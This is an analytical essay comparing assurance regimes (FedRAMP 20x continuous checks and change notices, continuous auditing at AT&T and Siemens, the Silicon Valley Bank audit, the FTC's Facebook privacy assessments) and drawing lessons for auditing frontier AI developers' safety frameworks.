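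Anyone applying for a 20x certification must already follow the new rules on changes. From 1 January 2027, existing holders and providers under the traditional rules must follow them too, with grace periods for both groups. Until then, providers under the traditional rules can either ask for approval of a change or give notice of it.

### A Key Security Indicator as a daily check

Unlike a traditional control, which specifies a protection that the provider must have, a Key Security Indicator specifies an outcome that the provider must demonstrate with its own measurements. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to "persistently" review its machines to ensure that their settings limit incoming and outgoing network traffic, but lets the provider design the test.

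Suppose a provider has 400 servers, and each should accept connections only on port 443, the channel for encrypted web traffic. Every night a program reads each server's firewall settings and compares them with the approved ones. It then tries to connect on other ports, to see whether the firewall really blocks the attempt. The record of one night's run might look like this (the field names and numbers are invented):

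```json
{
  "indicator": "KSI-CNA-RNT",
  "run_at": "2027-03-09T02:00:00Z",
  "servers_in_inventory": 400,
  "servers_checked": 400,
  "settings_match_approved": 399,
  "forbidden_connections_blocked": 399,
  "failures": [{"server": "web-217", "open_port": 22}],
  "status": "fail"
}
```

Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, providers had to run automated checks at least every seven days for low-impact services and every three days for moderate-impact ones. If a check found, for example, that a server accepted connections on port 22, which administrators use to log in remotely, the provider had to treat this as a vulnerability and address it. The same applied if the check failed to run.

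In the final rules, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires a Class C provider to supply daily data for each indicator, going back up to a year where available, and a summary of the past 30 days. The nightly check would produce 146,000 server results a year, whereas a SOC 2 auditor might sample 25. If the program stopped running for two weeks, the daily data would show the gap, but a small random sample could miss it.

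A mistake in the program's code could still make all 146,000 results wrong in the same way.

### What the assessor still does

The assessor therefore has to examine the program as well as its output. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor verifies that the provider has put in place what it documented, such as firewall settings, and validates that those settings actually block traffic. The assessor must examine the measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, and can't simply review documents or screenshots. An assessor who followed this rule could not have accepted the laptop screenshots that Delve allegedly collected.

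Under the pilot rules, the assessor also had to test whether the checks covered everything they should. If the provider's inventory omitted 20 servers, the record above would still show 400 out of 400 checked. The assessor could compare the inventory with the hosting company's bills. They could also open a forbidden port on a test server and see whether that night's run reported it.

Some of the work can't be automated. FedRAMP tells assessors to interview the provider's engineers about how the system could fail, then test their explanations. The assessor summarizes the findings for each indicator, and the provider puts the summaries in its record. The assessor has to check that the provider hasn't changed the meaning of the summaries.

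Assessors may also advise the provider on how to improve its checks, unless this would compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP says such collaboration "does not weaken independence", but that seems too confident. An assessor who suggests how to write a check and evaluates it a month later is close to reviewing their own work, which the IIA warns internal auditors against.

The assessor must cover every indicator at least once a year. This is stricter than the traditional rules, which let some controls go three years without a test, but much less frequent than the automated checks, which run daily. Suppose that, the day after an assessment, an engineer broke the program that checks the firewall, so that it always reported a pass. Agencies could receive passing results every day for almost a year before the independent assessor examined the program again.

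### From asking permission to giving notice

FedRAMP treats a change as significant if it is likely to substantially affect a system's security or privacy. The old and new rules use nearly the same categories and examples, but different procedures. The table combines FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which describes the approval process, with FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

| Category | Example | Older rule | Newer rule |
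|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, extra server capacity | No approval | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Agency approves first | Notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that sends federal data to a new outside service | Agency approves first | Notice at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after completing the tests |
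| Class change | Moving the whole service to a higher level | Agency approves first | New assessment |

Each notice must contain ten items:

1. the service's FedRAMP ID
2. the assessor's name, if there is one
3. any vulnerability the change is meant to fix
4. the category, with an explanation
5. a short description
6. the reason for the change
7. the effect on customers
8. the plan and timeline, including tests
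9. the analysis of the business or security impact
10. the name and title of the person who approved it

The older request form had almost the same list, so providers save little writing here. They save the wait for an answer.

Providers must keep a year of notices available in human-readable form and in machine-readable JSON. They must also keep records of how they classified each potential significant change. FedRAMP can ask for these records, but agencies don't receive them by default. In an emergency, a provider can make a significant change first and send the paperwork afterwards. If a provider is under a corrective action plan, FedRAMP can make it ask for approval again.

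If a provider's AI assistant summarizes documents for agencies, starting to send some of those documents to another company's translation service would be a transformative change.

Under the older rule, the provider meets the agency on 1 March 2027 and presents its analysis of the security impact. It writes a change request and hires an assessor, who writes a test plan. The agency must review and approve both before the provider can connect the translation service. The assessor then tests the result and reports to the agency, which accepts the change or makes the provider fix or reverse it. If the process takes the 4 to 12 months that the trade group described, it ends between July 2027 and March 2028.

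Under the newer rule, the same change could follow this schedule:

| Date in 2027 | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Notifies agencies of its initial plans and the likely risks |
| 29 March | Sends the final plans |
| 12 April | Starts the change |
| 16 April | Finishes |
| 23 April | Last day to report that it has finished |
| 30 April | Completes its tests |
| 7 May | Last day to report the results and any new risks |
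| 28 May | Last day to update its user guides and other public material |

The translation service is running within seven weeks, but the older process included an independent test of the change and gave the agency two chances to refuse it. FedRAMP now says only that a provider "should" have an assessor review a transformative change beforehand, and only where the change needs human judgment. An agency can still object or stop using the service, but if it doesn't respond, the change goes ahead. Under the older rule, the provider usually had to wait.

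### The case for and against the redesign

FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that providers should not need the government's permission to improve their own services "just because they have a government customer". Waiting for permission can also leave an agency on an older, less secure version for months. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a case study by a participant in the first pilot, similarly found that manual point-in-time assessment had struggled to keep pace with cloud software.

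The change in procedure may also reduce oversight less than it seems to. The value of an approval depends on the official's review, and inspectors general found officials who had not read the required documents. The approval step mostly added delay where nobody was reading the requests, but agencies that read them carefully have lost a real power to withhold approval.

Automated checks could also reveal problems that the monthly scans miss. One indicator requires providers to automate the rotation of digital keys. A daily list of every key a service accepts might have exposed the old signing key used in the 2023 email theft. Under 20x, however, the provider decides which keys to list.

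This freedom is the indicators' main weakness. In *Key Security Indicators*, its guidance for providers, FedRAMP calls itself "intentionally vague" about what they should do, and it sets no specific numbers in most cases. A provider could read its firewall settings every night, never test whether the firewall blocks a forbidden connection, and still have a full year of passes. It can also explain why it has no measure for an indicator. In the first pilot, FedRAMP accepted general statements about staff numbers or budgets as evidence that a provider had the resources for security. At the moderate level, it planned to require automated evidence of what security staff did.

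FedRAMP expects providers to compete for agencies' business by publishing better measurements. This will work only if agencies compare the measurements, and many lack the staff to do that.

Providers also have a reason to underrate their own changes. According to FedRAMP's guidance, an adaptive change needs "some careful planning" and a transformative one needs significant new design and testing. Many changes could fit either description, and a provider that chooses "adaptive" avoids six weeks of advance notice. FedRAMP can inspect the classification records, but only if its staff have time. In 2025 it called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk, and it reviewed only half of the first pilot's 26 submissions during that phase, partly because of a government shutdown. Former staff and contractors told ProPublica that the program was now little more than a rubber stamp for industry,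 although the case ProPublica investigated in detail, GCC High, went through the older process.

FedRAMP 20x only partly reduces documentation. Assessors no longer write a separate plan and report, and a regularly updated record replaces the old security plan. But assessors now have to cover hundreds of individual FedRAMP rules, which the program admits expands their work "considerably".

The early results are mostly counts of certifications, which are evidence of speed but not of security. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show this. No provider has spent a full year under the final rules, so it is too early to know whether the daily checks stay accurate between assessments or how often providers misclassify changes.

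### Applying the categories to AI models

The mapping below is only an illustration. FedRAMP's rules protect government data, and FedRAMP has not proposed using them for safety frameworks. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training. Post-training is later training that shapes the model's behavior and can add skills.

| Change | Category in this illustration | What the developer would do |
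|---|---|---|
| Minor update, such as a fix to the software that runs the model | Routine recurring | Record the change and why it counts as minor |
| New post-training run on an existing base model | Adaptive | Notify the regulator and auditor within 10 business days after release, with new test results |
| New base model | Transformative | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before release, then report the release and the test results |
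| Any model that crosses a danger threshold | Class change | Get a new outside assessment before release |

Going by FedRAMP's own examples, however, a new base model would probably count as an adaptive change if OpenAI put it into the version of ChatGPT that agencies use and the service handled federal data as before. Agencies might not hear of it until two weeks later. This is reasonable for data security, because the servers and access rules may be the same as before. It would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, which can change a great deal even if everything around the model stays the same.

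Post-training is the hardest case to classify. A long run can give a model abilities its predecessor lacked, so it would be safer to classify the model by its test results than by the kind of training it had. But those results may arrive shortly before the planned release. If they moved the model into the transformative category, the developer would have to wait six weeks, which would give it a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret the results generously.

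The developer would also classify its own changes, so its staff could label a new model a minor update, as in the invented exception table. An auditor could catch such mistakes by reclassifying every change in the deployment logs, including those the developer considered routine. This would be most useful soon after each release, since an auditor who did it once a year might not find an error until the developer had replaced the model.

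Six weeks' notice is also long compared with the time between some releases. A developer that released a new base model every two months would be in a notice period about 70% of the time, and one that released every four weeks would have to announce each model before releasing the previous one. Early notices would describe models still in training, so the final notice, two weeks before release, would probably be the first to contain useful test results.

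Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, so a safety framework that covers internal use would need to count the notice period from the first internal use. Even then, a notice would not establish whether the last audit still applied to the new model, so some proposals would make audit findings expire automatically after a major change.

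## Continuous auditing in finance: the idea, the pilots and the limited uptake

Accountants proposed automated daily checks more than 30 years before FedRAMP 20x. By the late 1980s, large companies ran their accounts on mainframes, and an auditor who read a few days of records once a year saw very few of the transactions. Researchers designed continuous auditing to fix this. Many internal audit departments have since adopted some form of it, but outside auditors still publish their opinions once a year.

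### Two early designs

*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy 2018, first published in 1989) describes placing the auditor's code inside the client's software. This code, called an embedded audit module, continuously captures information of interest to the auditor. For example, a module in a payments program might copy to the auditor every payment above $10,000 that the same clerk both entered and approved, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample to find them.

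*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the phone company's internal auditors. The system left the audited software mostly unchanged. The mainframes already produced regular management reports, and *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) reports that the only change was an instruction to send the auditors a copy. Code embedded in a large system can slow it down, so Vasarhelyi planned to add embedded modules later, when the company was replacing or revising the software anyway.

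The AT&T design was easier to install than an embedded module, but its auditors saw only what management's own programs put in the reports. An embedded module can capture individual transactions, though it runs on a machine the client controls.

In 1999, the Canadian and American institutes of accountants defined continuous auditing as a method that lets independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports issued "simultaneously with, or a short time after, the occurrence of events" (quoted in Walker's 2015 master's thesis, *Continuous IT System Auditing*). AT&T's system did not really meet this definition, because the auditors worked for AT&T and the system produced alarms for them, not assurance for outsiders. Most of what companies now call continuous auditing does not meet it for the same reason.

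### From the data feed to a conclusion

The IIA's *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing* lists four steps: choose a strategy, arrange a regular supply of data, build indicators, and report and manage the results. Vasarhelyi illustrates the middle steps with a simplified system for billing long-distance calls. Local phone companies send call records on magnetic tape. The system turns the tapes into datasets, sorts the calls by customer, prices them, applies discounts and prints the bills.

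First, a gateway computer checks for new reports about every ten minutes and forwards them to the auditors' workstation, where a program extracts the figures the auditors need and stores them in a database. These figures, such as the number of bills due and the total dollars billed, are called metrics.

The auditors then write rules. The simplest rules compare a metric with a fixed standard or check for a required electronic signature, while others look for patterns. For example, a manager authorized to approve purchases of up to $1,000 can split a larger purchase into several small ones that would each pass a simple check, so the auditors also keep statistics on who approves what.

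The next step is to model how the flows should relate to each other. Some of these relations are exact. For example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed the system's checks, minus any increase in invoices held back for later. Suppose the system receives $5.0 million of invoices, rejects $0.2 million and holds back $0.3 million more than the day before. It should bill $4.5 million, so if the bills total $4.1 million, $0.4 million is missing.

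Other relations hold only on average. In Vasarhelyi's example, it takes 2.3 tapes to make one dataset, a dataset contains 130,000 calls, a call costs $0.71, and 47% of customers get a 25% discount. Each tape should therefore lead to bills of about:

130,000 ÷ 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

A day with 100 tapes should produce bills of about $3.5 million. But if the number of tapes per dataset normally varies between 1.8 and 2.8, as in one of Vasarhelyi's illustrations, any total from $2.9 million to $4.5 million is normal. A fault that lost 15% of the calls would lower the total to about $3.0 million and would not set off an alarm. Auditors can narrow the range by treating different suppliers separately, since the independent phone companies average 0.7 tapes per dataset and the Bell companies average 2.7.

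The choice of metric also matters, because an auditor who counts only records can underestimate a problem. In Vasarhelyi's made-up figures for an electricity company, 5 of 1,010 billing records (0.5%) fail a certain check, but those five account for 4.1% of the electricity.

When a figure falls outside its limits, the system raises an alarm. Vasarhelyi recommends several levels of alarm. Minor alarms concern faults in the auditing system itself, and low-level alarms go to operating managers. More serious alarms go to the auditor and trigger an "exception audit", and the most serious also go to top management.

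The $400,000 could be missing because nobody loaded one region's file, or because of fraud. The auditor traces the gap back through the stages of billing until the totals agree, then decides whether a control failed.

If there are no alarms, the auditor can conclude only that billing was free of the failures the rules cover. Vasarhelyi admits that the AT&T team did "very little validation" of the rules it built in. Automation can also remove the supervisor who would have noticed something odd that no programmer anticipated.

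### The pilot at Siemens

In 2005, the engineering company Siemens was struggling to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened financial reporting. According to Walker, auditing one site's SAP business software took almost 70 person-days, so Siemens could visit each site only once every two years, which was not often enough.

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a pilot in Siemens's US internal IT audit department. The researchers built a separate system that could read from the company's business software but not change anything in it. This avoids some of the trouble with embedded modules, because the auditors can't accidentally break the system they are auditing and the checking code sits outside it.

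Siemens first estimated that it could automate 25% of its audit actions. Walker reports that the figure rose to 68% once the auditors had worked through the actions and redesigned some of the manual ones. Walker also reports that half of the controls in the pilot needed little or no change to work with the new system, and about another quarter could work after redesign. Alles and colleagues concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's judgment can be turned into formal rules.

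That conclusion seems right for this kind of audit, which largely concerns software settings. But the share of audit actions that were automated doesn't show how much of the risk was covered. The remaining quarter or third needed human judgment and could cover the most important controls.

The financial case is weaker. Walker calculates that a $1 million system would have saved Siemens $53 million in its first year and $271 million over five. This estimate extends a scenario that the internal audit team had used to justify the project, so it is not a measured saving. It holds only if compliance labor cost about $80 million a year and automating 68% of the actions removed 68% of that cost. The remaining actions were probably the slow ones, so the real saving was probably smaller.

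### Floods of alarms

Alles and colleagues also found it critical to manage alarms and prevent floods of them. To see why, suppose a system checks 200 metrics every day, and each follows a bell curve around its average. The auditor has to choose how many standard deviations a metric may stray from its average before the alarm goes off. The table shows how well each threshold detects a fault that shifts one metric by two standard deviations, if each day's variation is independent of the last.

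| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms | Chance of detecting the fault on the first day | Chance of detecting it within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 a day | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 9 a day | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 1 every two days | 16% | 70% |
| 4 | 1 every 11 weeks | 2% | 15% |

An auditor who has to investigate nine false alarms a day will soon stop looking at them carefully. A threshold of three standard deviations keeps the workload reasonable. The test runs daily, so a lasting fault has seven chances a week to trigger it, but a fault that lasts only a day will usually go undetected.

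Alles and colleagues dealt with floods of alarms by arranging them in a hierarchy and sending each to people according to their role. An alarm about a changed password setting, for example, might go to the system's administrator and reach the auditor only if the administrator didn't fix the setting. This saves the auditor time, but if managers receive and close most of the alarms, the system is closer to monitoring than auditing.

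Setting the thresholds also requires knowing what is normal, and Vasarhelyi thought most organizations lacked the data to do this. AT&T first tried this on a system that was changing rapidly, so the team started with basic checks and added more as the auditors learned. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with any alarm based on how people use its models. If it released a model every two months, it would have about 60 days of data on normal use before the next release changed usage patterns.

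### How many companies use it

In *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012) surveyed members of a professional association for accountants in May 2011. They compared their results with those of the accounting firms PwC, KPMG and Grant Thornton.

| Survey | Fully in place | Partly in place | Planned | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
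| PwC, 2006 | 13% | 37% | 31% | 19% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 13% | 3% | 77% |
| Grant Thornton, 2011 | 33% (with partly in place) | | 67% (with no plans) | |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 | 21% | 22% | 16% | 40% |

The surveys asked different people, so the table can't show a trend. Gonzalez and colleagues got only 210 usable answers from 9,013 emails, a response rate of 2.3%. People whose companies used continuous auditing were probably more likely to reply, in which case the 43% figure is too high. But if the companies in PwC's survey had carried out their plans, about 81% would have had at least a partial system within a few years. None of the later surveys found a share close to that.

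Many of these systems also did not run continuously. In the 2011 survey, 61% of companies with a system ran it monthly or quarterly, about 12% daily and 13% in real time. Internal audit was responsible for the system at 77% of these companies. These surveys are old, and AI tools have since made it much easier to write tests and sort alarms, so the figures may well be higher today.

### Why outside opinions stayed annual

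Unfamiliarity seems to explain the low uptake better than cost does. Vasarhelyi expected continuous auditing to cost more to start than an ordinary audit, because the knowledge needed to write the rules was scattered among manuals, managers and the software itself. But when Gonzalez and colleagues asked companies without a system why they had no plans for one, only 17% mentioned money and 20% a lack of expertise, while 76% said they had not looked into it. Those 76% would not have known what a system would cost. Compact's 2013 article *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring* similarly attributes low adoption to companies not knowing how to apply the method or make a business case for it.

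Even companies with working continuous auditing programs may not use them on their biggest risks. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the internal audit team at the electricity company AEP took about three years to get much out of its program. The team now uses it on low-risk areas so that its eight members have time for new risks, such as data privacy. This is sensible, but it means the most frequent tests cover the areas that worry the auditors least.

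Internal auditors also get too many alarms, so this problem can't fully explain why continuous auditing stayed inside companies. It is worse for an outside auditor, who would have to resolve every serious alarm before signing an opinion.

Auditor independence is a better explanation for the limited uptake. Vasarhelyi wanted auditors to be involved in controls "from cradle-to-grave", including their design and operation. Internal auditors can do some of this, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars outside auditors from designing a client's financial information systems or running its internal audit function.

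An outside auditor could still install code that only reads data, as the Siemens system did, so that it couldn't alter the client's records. But read-only access doesn't settle when the auditor should report the errors it finds. If the auditor tells managers about every error the next morning, they may stop looking for errors themselves, and by the end of the year the auditor will be giving an opinion on controls that depend on its own code. If the auditor waits until the annual report, most of the benefit of daily testing is lost.

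Liability may also have limited uptake. Investors can sue over a bad audit opinion, and an auditor who signed one every month would have 12 a year to defend instead of one, each with less time for late invoices and corrections to arrive. But finding an error in February instead of the following January should limit the damage. It is hard to know how much liability matters without evidence on how courts would treat monthly opinions.

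Weak demand probably matters more. Listed companies pay for an annual opinion because the law requires one, and few have any reason to buy more. Siemens automated its audits when it could not comply with a new law by other means. Gonzalez and colleagues found that pressure from people inside or outside the company helped predict whether respondents intended to adopt continuous auditing. Expected improvements in performance were the main reason companies planned to adopt continuous monitoring, but not the main reason they planned to adopt continuous auditing.

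Demand and independence together explain the pattern fairly well. Managers can use an alarm immediately, and internal auditors are allowed to give it to them. Investors have no right to see it, and outside auditors have little to gain from producing it. A law that requires an annual report on an AI developer's safety framework would probably have the same result, with the public getting one report a year even if the auditor ran software every day.

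### Year-end opinions and Silicon Valley Bank

A company's annual financial audit covers its income and cash flows for the whole year, and its assets and debts on the last day. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the outside auditor of a larger listed company also gives an opinion on its internal controls over financial reporting, but only as of the last day of the year. A company can therefore get a clean opinion even if a control failed from January to September, provided it repaired the control and the control then worked for long enough for the auditor to test it. In a SOC 2 Type II report, the same failure would appear as an exception. If a frontier developer skipped a release sign-off in March and fixed the procedure in October, a year-end opinion could leave out the March release.

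The PCAOB's standard for these opinions also lets auditors reuse some old evidence. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, gives the example of a three-way match, in which software pays a supplier only if the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree within a permitted difference. The tester enters one case that should pass and one that exceeds that difference. If the software handles both correctly, the auditor may rely on the match the following year without repeating the test, provided the general IT controls, such as those over program changes, still work. The AUASB does not let auditors of other kinds of control carry evidence forward like this.

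Vasarhelyi cautions that a program that passed every test and that nobody has changed since can still start to go wrong because a system that feeds it data has changed.

Even a recent opinion on well-tested controls leaves a lot out. On 24 February 2023, KPMG signed clean opinions on Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 accounts and its year-end controls over financial reporting. Regulators closed the bank 14 days later, on 10 March, when those opinions were still very recent by the standards of any regime covered so far.

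The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it record bonds at cost if it intended to hold them to maturity, and a note to the accounts disclosed that these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value. The bank's equity was about $16 billion. When depositors lost confidence, they withdrew $42 billion in one day.

An audit opinion covers whether the accounts present a company's position fairly under the accounting rules, not whether the business is sound. The bank's accounts disclosed the loss. US auditors must also consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can survive for up to a year after the date of its accounts. KPMG gave no such warning, and people still disagree about whether it should have. Daily auditing of the bank's controls over financial reporting would not have helped much, because the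 danger came from what the bank owned and how quickly its depositors could withdraw their money. Similarly, a clean report on an AI developer's compliance with a weak safety framework would not show that its systems are safe.

### Internal audit at frontier developers

Continuous auditing has worked mostly inside companies, so a frontier developer could start with internal auditing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team that reports to the board instead of to the executives who decide on releases. They point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has signatories make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage severe risks. An internal audit team could provide that assurance.

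Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. Audits of models check, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can do. Audits of the surrounding systems cover the security of model weights, logs and the response to incidents. Audits of governance cover release decisions and who can override them. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and cause the most friction with releases, and findings about governance to last longest. They therefore favor auditing different controls at different frequencies. They cite an interval of about 110 days between major releases, at which pace an annual audit would cover three or four models at once.

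The company could hire its own auditors, contract the work out, or combine an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues think the combination makes it easier to give people different levels of access to secrets, and that the outside specialists add credibility. An entirely internal team could protect sensitive information more easily, but would find it harder to convince anyone outside the company that it was independent.

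Some of AT&T's method would transfer directly to AI developers. Every night, a program could compare the list of models in use with the list of signed approvals, much as the billing system compared invoices with bills. In the invented exception table for a safety framework, an officer signed three days after a release, and readers learned of it 11 months later. A nightly comparison would have raised an alarm the morning after the release. It would be far less useful for judging whether the officer had good evidence for signing.

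However, the alarm would go to the company's own auditors and board, and if they ignored it, outsiders might not know. Walker's thesis includes a proposal that external auditors certify a company's continuous auditing system instead of repeating its tests. For a frontier developer, an outside auditor could examine the nightly program a few times a year and add an unapproved test model to see whether the alarm goes off. A regulator would still need to receive the alarms directly, because a certificate would not show what the program had found last week.

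## The privacy assessments of Facebook ordered by the US Federal Trade Commission

A company must buy an audit that a regulator orders, so the weak demand that kept continuous auditing inside companies should not matter in such cases. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to have an independent assessor examine its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC gave the program a clean report for February 2015 to February 2017. In that period, Facebook's executives learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misused the data of millions of users.

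### What the 2012 order required

The order settled charges that Facebook had misled people about who could see their data. When someone installed an app, Facebook also gave the app's developer data about that person's friends, including posts the friends had restricted to "Only Friends".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which accuses Facebook of breaking the FTC's order, quotes the order's main terms. Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" with controls suited to its size and the sensitivity of the data. A "qualified, objective, independent" professional then had to list the controls, explain how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they had worked throughout the reporting period. This is period-of-time assurance. Gray (*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, 2018),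 a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society who had previously worked at the FTC, thinks the reports were probably a form of SOC 2.

The first assessment was due within 180 days, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Facebook had to give the FTC the later ones only on request. One FTC official predicted that each assessment might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

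### The report and the Cambridge Analytica affair

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says Cambridge Analytica's data collection took place in 2014–2016 and affected 87 million users. The table lists the main events alongside PwC's audit period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2014 | Facebook announces that apps will lose access to data about users' friends, but gives existing apps another year |
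| 12 February 2015 | PwC's audit period begins |
| 30 April 2015 | Most apps lose access to friends' data. Dozens of developers privately keep it, some until 2018 |
| December 2015 | Facebook's executives learn of the misuse |
| 11 February 2017 | The audit period ends |
| 12 April 2017 | PwC dates its report |
| 1 June 2017 | FTC staff ask Facebook how the report treats acquisitions |
| March 2018 | News reports turn the affair into a public scandal |

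Facebook's executives learned of the misuse about ten months into a 24-month period, and the reporting lag was two months. By the earlier formula, the first report that could cover their discovery would come 24 − 10 + 2 = 16 months after they made it. That is a long delay, but a faster report would not have helped if it had reached the same conclusion.

PwC organized its work around assertions by Facebook's management about the privacy program. In a letter to the FTC about the 2013–2015 assessment, Facebook (2015) described nine assertions supported by 61 controls. The controls included staff training, security checks, and an annual assessment of privacy risks. During the next period, Facebook added a control for risks from companies it bought. PwC tested how Facebook assessed those risks and whether it applied its controls to those companies.

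The 2017 report lists the controls, PwC's tests of them and the results, but the public version is heavily redacted. PwC concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy. CBS News reported that the document did not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

### Why the report was clean

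Gray criticizes the narrow scope of these assessments. In the 2013–2015 assessment, for example, PwC left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently, except where those companies used Facebook's own controls. This could have concealed problems at those companies, but it doesn't explain why the Cambridge Analytica affair is missing from the assessments, because the data came through Facebook's own app platform. FTC staff questioned the scope of both the 2015 and 2017 reports, but they asked about acquisitions. PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed them on to the FTC.

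Gray complains more broadly that an assessor who relies on management's assertions will rarely find what management has overlooked. At worst, the reasoning is circular, because the assessor certifies that the program is reasonable on the basis of management's statement that it is. But every SOC 2 report also starts with an assertion by management, which the auditor is still supposed to test. Gray accepts that a detailed, well-designed attestation would look "very much like an audit".

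The quality of PwC's tests therefore matters more than the use of assertions, and the redactions make it hard to judge. Some evidence suggests the tests were weak. According to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019), FTC chairman Joe Simons wrote to a senator that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors who were "insufficiently rigorous", in the Facebook case and others, by not approving them again. Simons didn't name the firm, but older documents identify it as PwC. The FTC evidently could reject an assessor before 2019, but PwC had completed three assessments by then.

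Facebook may also have withheld information from its assessor. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook punished app developers less severely or more slowly for breaking its rules if they were more financially valuable to it, and that it never told its assessor about this practice. Facebook settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The quoted terms of the 2012 order require an independent assessment but don't expressly require Facebook to tell the assessor everything relevant.

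Even if Facebook did not disclose this practice, PwC could have looked for it by sampling developers who broke the rules and checking whether Facebook's business partners received lighter penalties. This test would have required a complete list of violations, and the complaint alleges that Facebook's records were poor. In 2018, Facebook could not establish where most of the data had gone after developers took it. Gray had noticed that the public assessments contained no map of how data moved in and out of the company. Without one, an assessor can hardly tell whether any data has gone where it should not.

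The best-supported explanation is that Facebook chose what PwC would test. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes an audit, which uses predefined criteria, from an assessment, which uses the company's own standard. The accounting profession had published detailed privacy principles that could have served as outside criteria. Facebook said it used them as a benchmark, but Gray found that Facebook's assertions did not reflect them. Gray also quotes a security expert who said that companies set their own standard in a similar kind of certification.

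Facebook put some phone makers through a certification process before letting them retrieve users' personal data. In 2013, PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether they followed its rules, and warned that this made badly implemented privacy settings harder to detect. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that Facebook then replaced the control with one that only required phone makers to agree to its data use policy. In the next two assessments, PwC tested whether they had agreed and found no exceptions.

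Truthdig's *Facebook Let Smartphone Companies Access Your Private Data* quotes The New York Times as reporting that the FTC's public version of the 2013 report omitted PwC's finding. Gizmodo reports that an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who had obtained Facebook's account of the episode, saw no evidence that Facebook ever fixed the problem. Facebook replied that PwC's assessments had included controls on these partners. Both statements can be true, because PwC did test a control, but that control no longer addressed the weakness PwC had found.

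The controls on app developers had the same flaw. The complaint alleges that Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them data. Developers ticked a box to accept its rules, and Facebook punished violations it later learned of. A developer could tick the box and pass the data to a political consultant, and an assessor would find no exception, because Facebook had carried out its control as described. PwC could therefore have given a clean opinion even if it had known about Cambridge Analytica.

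Google's assessments suggest the problem was wider than Facebook. PwC assessed Google under a similar order and gave it a clean report in 2012. That year the FTC accused Google of breaking the order, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. The public version of PwC's assessment did not mention the bypass, although the assessment covered the months in which it took place. In both the Facebook and Google cases, journalists did more than the assessor to alert the FTC.

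### What changed in 2019

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in the 2019 settlement, and the FTC rewrote the order. Most of the changes in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) address a failure described above.

Facebook still selects the assessor, but a committee of independent directors and an FTC official must approve the choice, and the Justice Department has the same right of approval. Gray had proposed that the FTC itself hire the assessor at the company's expense. The assessor must keep its documents for five years and hand them to the FTC within ten days of a request, and can't refuse on grounds of confidentiality.

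The assessor must identify gaps in the program, cite the evidence for each finding, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. The FTC (2019) added in its announcement that assessments must rest on the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not mainly on management's statements. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. It must also base its punishment of developers on the seriousness of the violation, their history and the law, and can no longer consider their financial value.

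If Facebook changes a safeguard partway through a period, the assessor must judge the new version for the time it was in effect and separately explain the basis for the new version. Under this rule, PwC would have had to explain why a phone maker's agreement to a policy was an adequate safeguard, but the rule does not require Facebook to restore a stronger control.

Facebook now has 30 days to assess the risks of an incident once it confirms that an outside company has probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in violation of its terms. It must also report such incidents to the FTC. The Cambridge Analytica incident would easily have met the threshold. If Facebook had confirmed the misuse in December 2015, it would have had to complete its assessment by January 2016, about 15 months before the date of PwC's report. But the 30 days start only when Facebook confirms the incident,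 so a company that investigates slowly or keeps poor records can delay the deadline.

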